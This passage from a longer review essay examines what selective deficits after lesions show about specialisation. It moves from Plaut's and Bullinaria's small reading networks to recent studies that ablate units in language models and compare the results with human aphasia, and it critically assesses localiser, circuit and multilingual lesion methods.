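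A voxel groups cells because they lie close together, whereas a linear module groups units because they take part in the same matrix multiplication. The selected modules can also be at opposite ends of the model, so "region" here means only a set of parts that respond to a concept. The method doesn't depend on the analogy with voxels. It succeeds if changing these modules removes parachutes and spares other things.

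### Specialised without being local

Someone could defend the robot study by giving up localisation and claiming only specialisation. Most evidence for specialised parts in networks does not depend on position. For example, if a programmer renumbers the units in an ordinary network, it still needs the same units to recognise faces.

Renumbering the units is a useful test of any claim about regions in such a layer. The observation that removing a particular set of 20 units always shifts the robot's action to the right passes, because the set has the same effect wherever its members are in the list. A claim that the set has a role of its own would also pass, if there were evidence for it. The claim that neighbouring units share a function fails unless training gave the units positions. The claim that every new network develops regions with the same functions passes only if "regions" means similar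 groups of units, and the effect clusters were spread across networks about as they would be by random sorting.

Defining neighbours as units that behave alike would not help, because any set of specialised units would then be a region by definition, and "localisation" would mean nothing more than "specialisation".

Giving up localisation also weakens the experiment. If the 200-unit layer contains specialised units, they are scattered through the list, and the ten preset groups mix them together. If 40 of the 200 units responded mainly to left-hand bends, a group of 20 would contain four of them on average, and the chance of a given group containing ten or more would be well under 1%. All ten groups would be similar mixtures, and the differences between their shifts would depend largely on which weights happened to fall in each. Removing a block of cortex can reveal a specialised area because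 related cells lie together there. In a fully connected layer, researchers have to choose the units by what they do, as Yang's group did with its 20-task networks.

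## What selective deficits prove, from small reading models to language models

When researchers remove units chosen by what they do, a network may lose one ability and keep the rest. This may not mean that the network has a separate part for that ability. Psychologists had long inferred separate parts from similar losses in patients with brain damage, and in the 1990s they began to test this inference on small networks that read words. More recently, researchers have damaged language models and compared the results with *aphasia*, the loss of language after brain damage.

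### Opposite deficits in one reading network

Patient CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. This is a double dissociation, because each patient did better than the other on one kind of word. The traditional conclusion would be that the brain has separate parts for reading concrete and abstract words. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined the same pattern in a network with no such parts.

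Plaut had built the network with Tim Shallice. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that it maps a word's spelling to its meaning, and then the meaning to its pronunciation. The network learned 40 words. It has 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with ten hidden units between each stage and the next. Another ten units, called *clean-up* units, exchange signals with the meaning units to turn a roughly correct meaning into the exact one.

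Concrete words have more features of meaning in this network than abstract ones, so clean-up helps them more. Suppose a concrete word has 20 features, an abstract word has four, and damage leaves half of each word's features active. The concrete word's ten remaining features probably fit only that word, while the abstract word's two may fit several.

Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, because the clean-up units could still repair many of the concrete ones. Removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words, which relied on them more. Every word uses both pathways, so the double dissociation shows that the two kinds of word depend on the pathways to different degrees, not that either pathway is the part that reads concrete words.

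Plaut also compared lesions that removed equal numbers of randomly chosen connections from the same pathway. Their effects varied so much that damage to one pathway could produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have equally severe damage in the same place, and a study of one patient can't show whether that patient's deficit is typical of the damage.

### Larger networks and the word "module"

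John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached a different conclusion in the same year. They trained networks on items that follow a rule and items that break it, then damaged the networks in several ways. Their larger networks lost the exceptions before the regular items, and never the reverse.

Bullinaria explains why with a network that reads words aloud. Extra training on "dint" improves its reading of "tint", while extra training on the irregular word "pint" makes it worse. Regular words reinforce one another in this way, so the network learns them sooner and with a larger margin for error. It then takes more damage to make the network misread them.

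Damaged small networks sometimes lost regular items and kept exceptions, but this stopped when Bullinaria and Chater added hidden units. In a small network, one unit's contribution to an output can be larger than the total. If three units contribute 6, −5 and 1, the total is 2, and removing the first unit changes it to −4. If a hundred units contribute 0.02 each, the total is also 2, but removing any one of them leaves 1.98. Bullinaria found many of these oversized contributions in a network with 30 hidden units and very few in one with 100. To avoid them, he says, a network may need tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

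With only ten units in each hidden layer, Plaut's network was small enough to have this problem, which probably explains why random damage to one pathway could produce either deficit. The difference between the two pathways follows from what each one does, not from the network's size. Bullinaria accepts that difference and says the only disagreement is over whether to call the two pathways "modules". For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these. Bullinaria suggests that researchers stop using the word.

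He also found an exception to his and Chater's conclusion. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones during training, light damage mainly removed the regular items and heavy damage mainly removed the irregular ones. He could produce a double dissociation in a fully distributed network by choosing the amount of damage and comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections. This required a careful balance, but real languages have a similar one, since irregular words tend to be common because rare ones drop out of use or become regular.

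Opposite deficits can even come from different problems during learning. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained one network to form the past tense of English verbs. They either removed 80% of its connections before training or hid the regular ending, such as the "d" in "loved", in 60% of cases, to imitate a child who can't hear it well.

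| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often inaudible | 38% | 97% |

A psychologist who saw two groups of children with these scores might conclude that the brain has one system for rules and another for exceptions. Hiding the ending changes what the network learns from without damaging the network, so the experiment is a better warning against drawing that conclusion from developmental disorders than from strokes in adults.

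### Chance and the choice of patients

Damage to a single part can produce opposite deficits in two patients. Suppose mild damage leaves patient A with scores of 60% on one task and 90% on another, and severe damage to the same part leaves patient B with 40% and 20%. A does worse on the first task than on the second, and B does the reverse, but A outscores B on both. Performance on the second task may hold up under mild damage and then drop abruptly as the damage gets worse. This can't explain the deficits of CAV and PW, because each outscored the other on one kind of word.

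Chance could still explain some of these stronger cases. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett describe a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still produces apparent double dissociations, which they argue are just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose damage affects two tasks equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, about six will score at least 25 points lower on the first task than on the second, and about six will show the reverse. If researchers publish only the most striking cases, readers will see what looks like a double dissociation.

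How convincing this is depends on the size of the deficits. CAV's two scores were 19 points apart, which would be unremarkable under these assumptions. But Bullinaria also mentions a patient, WB, who could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Chance would practically never produce that gap, which is nine standard deviations.

The spread also shrinks as networks grow. If lesions remove random units that contribute independently, a network with 100 times as many units has about a tenth of the spread. Chance can still matter in a brain with billions of neurons, because a stroke destroys neighbouring cells together, so the number of separate patches matters more than the number of cells.

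### A "language network" in language models

To find the areas of a person's brain that process language, researchers often use a *localiser*, a short test that compares brain activity while the person reads sentences and while they read lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave this test to 18 language models. They used 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, all 12 items long, and recorded the activation of every unit at the output of each layer. They then ranked the units by

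t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

where m_S and m_N are the average sizes of a unit's activation for sentences and non-words, and s_S and s_N are the standard deviations. A high t means that the unit reliably responds more strongly to sentences. The researchers called the top 1% of units the model's language network. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this is about 1,311 of 131,072 units.

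With these units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", although it still produced the usual ending after losing the same number of random units. Across ten models and three sets of language tests, removing the top 0.125% of units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The selected units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences. When the researchers used only a small share of each model's units to predict activity in the human language areas, the selected units did better than random ones.

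The selected units clearly matter more than random ones, but these tests don't show that the units matter only for language. A model that can only write "fool" would fail a written test on any subject. Showing a selective loss would require a test the model could still pass without producing or understanding sentences.

The localiser has worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social understanding in four. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger test on 11 language models and five that also take images, reported in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They located social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and mathematical units by comparing hard sums with easy ones.

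Removing the 1% of units that the localiser ranked highest did no more damage than removing random units or the lowest-ranked ones. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did more damage. Removing the mathematical units also harmed social understanding more than removing the social units did, which is the opposite of what a double dissociation requires. The localiser may have been too narrow, since it used only ten stories of each kind and only addition and subtraction. But the result agrees with the earlier evidence that a unit's activity poorly predicts its importance.

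Independent component analysis, another method from brain imaging, gives results that vary with model size. It separates mixed signals into sources, and Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* to find groups of neurons that become active together. Masking key groups that contained less than 2% of the neurons significantly impaired the models. The researchers also extracted ten groups from one set of texts and counted how often similar ones appeared in other texts. The matches in their tables total 2,716 for GPT-2, 648 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 19 for one with 6 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten groups are too few. That is plausible, but it means the recurring groups in GPT-2 are weak evidence about larger models.

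### Outlier neurons and circuits

Hanna and colleagues have a different explanation for the damage that AlKhamissi and colleagues saw. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding these values too coarsely can ruin a model's performance. A localiser that looks for differences in activation might pick out these neurons because their activations are so large. Setting them to zero would then break the model whether or not they had anything to do with language.

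Large activations alone would not give a unit a high t, because multiplying all of its activations by 20 leaves t unchanged. But a unit with a large and nearly constant activation could still have a high t. Suppose one unit averages 1,000 for sentences and 998 for non-words, another averages 3 and 1, and both have a standard deviation of 2. Both have a t of about 11. Zero ablation removes about 1,000 from the first unit's activation, although only 2 of that reflects the difference between sentences and non-words.

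Random units are a weak control for this problem. If a model has a few crucial outliers, a random 1% of its units will usually include none of them. Mean ablation would be a better check, because it leaves the constant part of the activation in place.

Hanna's team looked for a language network in another way, by finding the *circuit* for each of ten tasks in five models. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. To test one, the researchers give everything outside it activations from an input with a different answer, and calculate its *faithfulness*:

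F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the intact model's score, m_0 is the score when the whole model gets the wrong activations, and m_C is the score when only the circuit keeps the right ones. If these scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the faithfulness is 0.875. The researchers required at least 0.85.

Five of the tasks tested the form of language, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The other five tested its use, such as knowing that a war that began in 1842 must end in a later year. The circuits for the five form tasks shared few connections, whereas they should share many if the models had a single network for linguistic form. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.15 for pairs of form tasks, 0.11 for pairs of use tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have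 an overlap of 0.11.

A division did appear when the researchers used the circuit for one task to do another. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two tasks of form and 0.14 between two tasks of use. It was only 0.01 or 0.05 between tasks of different types, depending on which type the circuit came from. Overlap and faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while a circuit's performance depends mostly on the important ones. These results support some specialisation for linguistic form, but not the unified language network that some neuroscientists describe in the brain.

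### Damaged models and people with aphasia

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, by Nathan Roll and colleagues at Stanford, makes the most detailed comparison with human patients. They studied five models of about 1 billion parameters from three families: Llama, Gemma and OLMo. Besides attention, these models have *feed-forward* layers, which process the information at each word separately. The researchers zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time. This produced 2,528 damaged versions and 112,426 scored answers.

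The models answered prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a text version of a clinical test. The team used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each answer for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words, invented words and drifting off the topic. Human experts had validated this scoring on 561 texts. For comparison, the team also scored 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech. Of these responses, 1,000 came from people without aphasia.

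Damage to attention and damage to feed-forward layers caused symptoms about equally often, in 56.8% and 59.4% of answers, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage led to more answers that were vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage led to relatively more problems with fluency and the sounds of words. This difference went in the same direction in all five models and for 18 of the 20 prompts. It also remained when the researchers matched lesions by the number of symptoms they caused, so it does not just reflect more severe damage.

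The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage is reliable but small. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.73 percentage points, rising to 8.05 when the researchers zeroed a whole matrix. Profiles from different model families were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.936 for attention damage and 0.944 for feed-forward damage, where 1 means that symptoms occur in the same proportions. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the average attention and feed-forward profiles are even more similar to each other, at above 0.99. The mix of symptoms may therefore depend more on the model's family than on which type of part is damaged.

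Damage to the earliest layers caused the most grammatical symptoms, while problems with fluency and word sounds peaked with damage about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. The researchers speculate that models do the essential processing in early layers and use later ones to refine the output.

Larger models were much harder to impair. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating any single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and ablating pairs of components had little effect. Symptoms appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. When they removed a quarter of the weights from one of the feed-forward matrices in those layers, 41% of answers became repetitive, compared with 2% for one of the attention matrices. We would expect single lesions to have little effect if other layers can compensate for a missing one, as in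 the earlier experiments on combined lesions. A map of single lesions in a small model may therefore not carry over to a larger one.

The damaged models did not fail much like people with aphasia.

| Symptom | Human responses | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

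The way symptoms combine differs even more. Experts scored 306 texts of human speech and 255 texts of models' answers. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the model texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the model texts did.

Some of the difference arises because the models always chose the most probable next word, which encourages repetition. The results for repetition and for combinations of symptoms changed under other settings. Pauses and laboured articulation are also hard to compare in written text. But these problems would not explain why the models so rarely had trouble finding words. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia reflects the particular way the human brain is organised and is not the inevitable result of damaging any system that uses language.

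### Studies that report human-like aphasias

Other researchers have reported a closer match. In Broca's aphasia, speech is effortful and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for units linked to each type in two related models. OLMoE divides each of its 16 feed-forward layers into 64 experts and uses eight at a time, while OLMo uses the whole layer for every word.

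They trained one copy of each model on speech from patients with Broca's aphasia and another on speech from patients with Wernicke's aphasia. For each weight, they multiplied its value by its gradient (how strongly training pushed it to change) and added up the sizes of these products over the training run. They then destroyed, in the original model, the 2% of units with the highest totals (about 20 experts in OLMoE) by replacing their weights with random numbers.

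To measure the damage, they used text versions of four parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. Its combined score runs from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 indicates aphasia. The intact models scored about 94 or 95. Destroying the linked units lowered the score much more than destroying random ones. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up doing similar damage, while in OLMoE the Wernicke lesions did more.

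The combined score measures the severity of aphasia, not its type, so these curves can't show that the two lesions caused different disorders. The method also favours weights that matter for producing text in general, so the targeted lesions would probably have done more damage than random ones even if neither type of aphasia had its own units. To show a difference in type, the researchers rely on examples. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE answered "Yes" after the Broca lesion, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after the Wernicke lesion. The researchers also used a classifier that could tell the two types of speech apart, but tested it on the models trained on patients' speech, not on the damaged ones.

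*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested directly whether the type of aphasia persists. It trained a classifier to distinguish several kinds of human aphasia, healthy speech and "model scrambles", meaning failures such as endless loops and stray brackets that no patient would produce. A search program then removed attention heads from a model until the classifier gave a chosen type of aphasia a probability above 0.5, and restored every head whose removal wasn't needed to stay above that threshold.

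Across 11 models, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. After losing 101 heads, Llama-2-13B responded to a request for the Cinderella story with broken fragments that the classifier labelled as Broca's aphasia, although it still answered that it knew the story. The study also tried the method from *Emergent modularity in large language models* (2025), by Chengcheng Wang and colleagues, which matched damaged models with groups of patients by the similarity of their words. It succeeded in only two of 42 attempts. The comparison is biased towards the newer method because the same classifier guided the search and judged the results, but human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

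The success did not carry over to new prompts. The Broca and Wernicke lesions generally made the models worse at language, but only one of 184 answers to other prompts showed the intended type of deficit. The two kinds of lesion also overlapped, with a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion also appearing in the other. Heads whose removal made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too. The search had apparently found sets of heads whose removal happened to produce the intended deficit in one story. If those heads had been responsible for grammar, removing them should have caused grammatical problems in other answers too.

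The type of aphasia did carry over when the researchers left the model intact and added a pattern to its activations. The pattern was the model's average activations while reading speech from one type of patient, minus its average activations while reading healthy speech. On new prompts, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of 76 answers as Broca-like after the Broca pattern was added, and 44 of 77 as Wernicke-like after the Wernicke pattern was added. The opposite labels were much rarer. But a model that has learned how different people write may just be imitating the patients, which is weak evidence of how it would fail if parts of it stopped working.

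Studies also differ on which layers, when damaged, produce a given symptom. The same paper describes experiments by Yang and colleagues (2026) on models that name pictures, in which damage to late layers produced invented words. Roll's team found invented words mainly after damage to the first half of a model. Both results may be right, since the tasks and models differ, but in that case neither establishes a general link between particular layers and symptoms.

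### Lesions in multilingual models

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, asked whether damaging a language model makes it worse at predicting activity in healthy brains. They used brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. For each point in the brain, they fitted a formula that predicts its activity from a model's activations, then measured how well the predictions correlated with new recordings.

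They then identified a core of weights that mattered for all three languages, and other weights that mattered mainly for one. Zeroing the most important 1% of the core lowered the correlation by 60.32% on average, but it also destroyed the models' ability to use language. In one model with 7 billion parameters, *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. This is far more than the number of word pieces in its vocabulary, so the model was doing worse than random guessing. Such a model would be expected to predict the brain badly, so the result doesn't show that the brain has a similar core.

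Removing the weights for one language was more informative because the models otherwise kept working. It mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of that language. Removing the English weights, for example, weakened predictions most for English listeners. A general collapse can't explain this pattern, so the pattern is good evidence that the models contain some parameters specialised for particular languages.

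The evidence about brains is weaker, because Cui and colleagues damaged only the models and each listener heard only one language. Removing the English weights would make a model represent English less accurately, and so predict an English listener's brain activity less well, even if all human brains processed every language in the same way. To learn whether one person's brain has separate parts for two languages, researchers would have to study people who speak both.

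### How much of the comparison with brain damage survives

Brains and language models both have small parts that matter far more than others of the same size. Damage to different parts can cause different problems, although the effects of attention and feed-forward lesions differ only slightly. Double dissociations remain useful in both, if researchers measure how much results vary between similar lesions and don't assume that a part does only the task that gets worse when it is damaged.

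The resemblance to particular human disorders is much weaker. The models' symptoms rarely combine into the classical types of aphasia, and lesions that imitated one type on a single prompt did not do so on others. A stroke damages neighbouring areas of the brain together, so symptoms that depend on those areas often appear together even if they have little else in common. The units of an ordinary language model have no such neighbours. Some of the difference between human and artificial aphasia may therefore come from the models' lack of localisation rather than a lack of specialised parts.

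The robot study claimed more similarity to the brain than any of these studies did, on less evidence. Its network had only one task, so removing a group of neurons could not reveal a selective loss of one task. The study also had no patients or animals whose errors could be compared with the robot's. Even a clear double dissociation would have shown only that two abilities depended differently on two groups of units. Showing that the network was organised like a human brain would still have required separate evidence.
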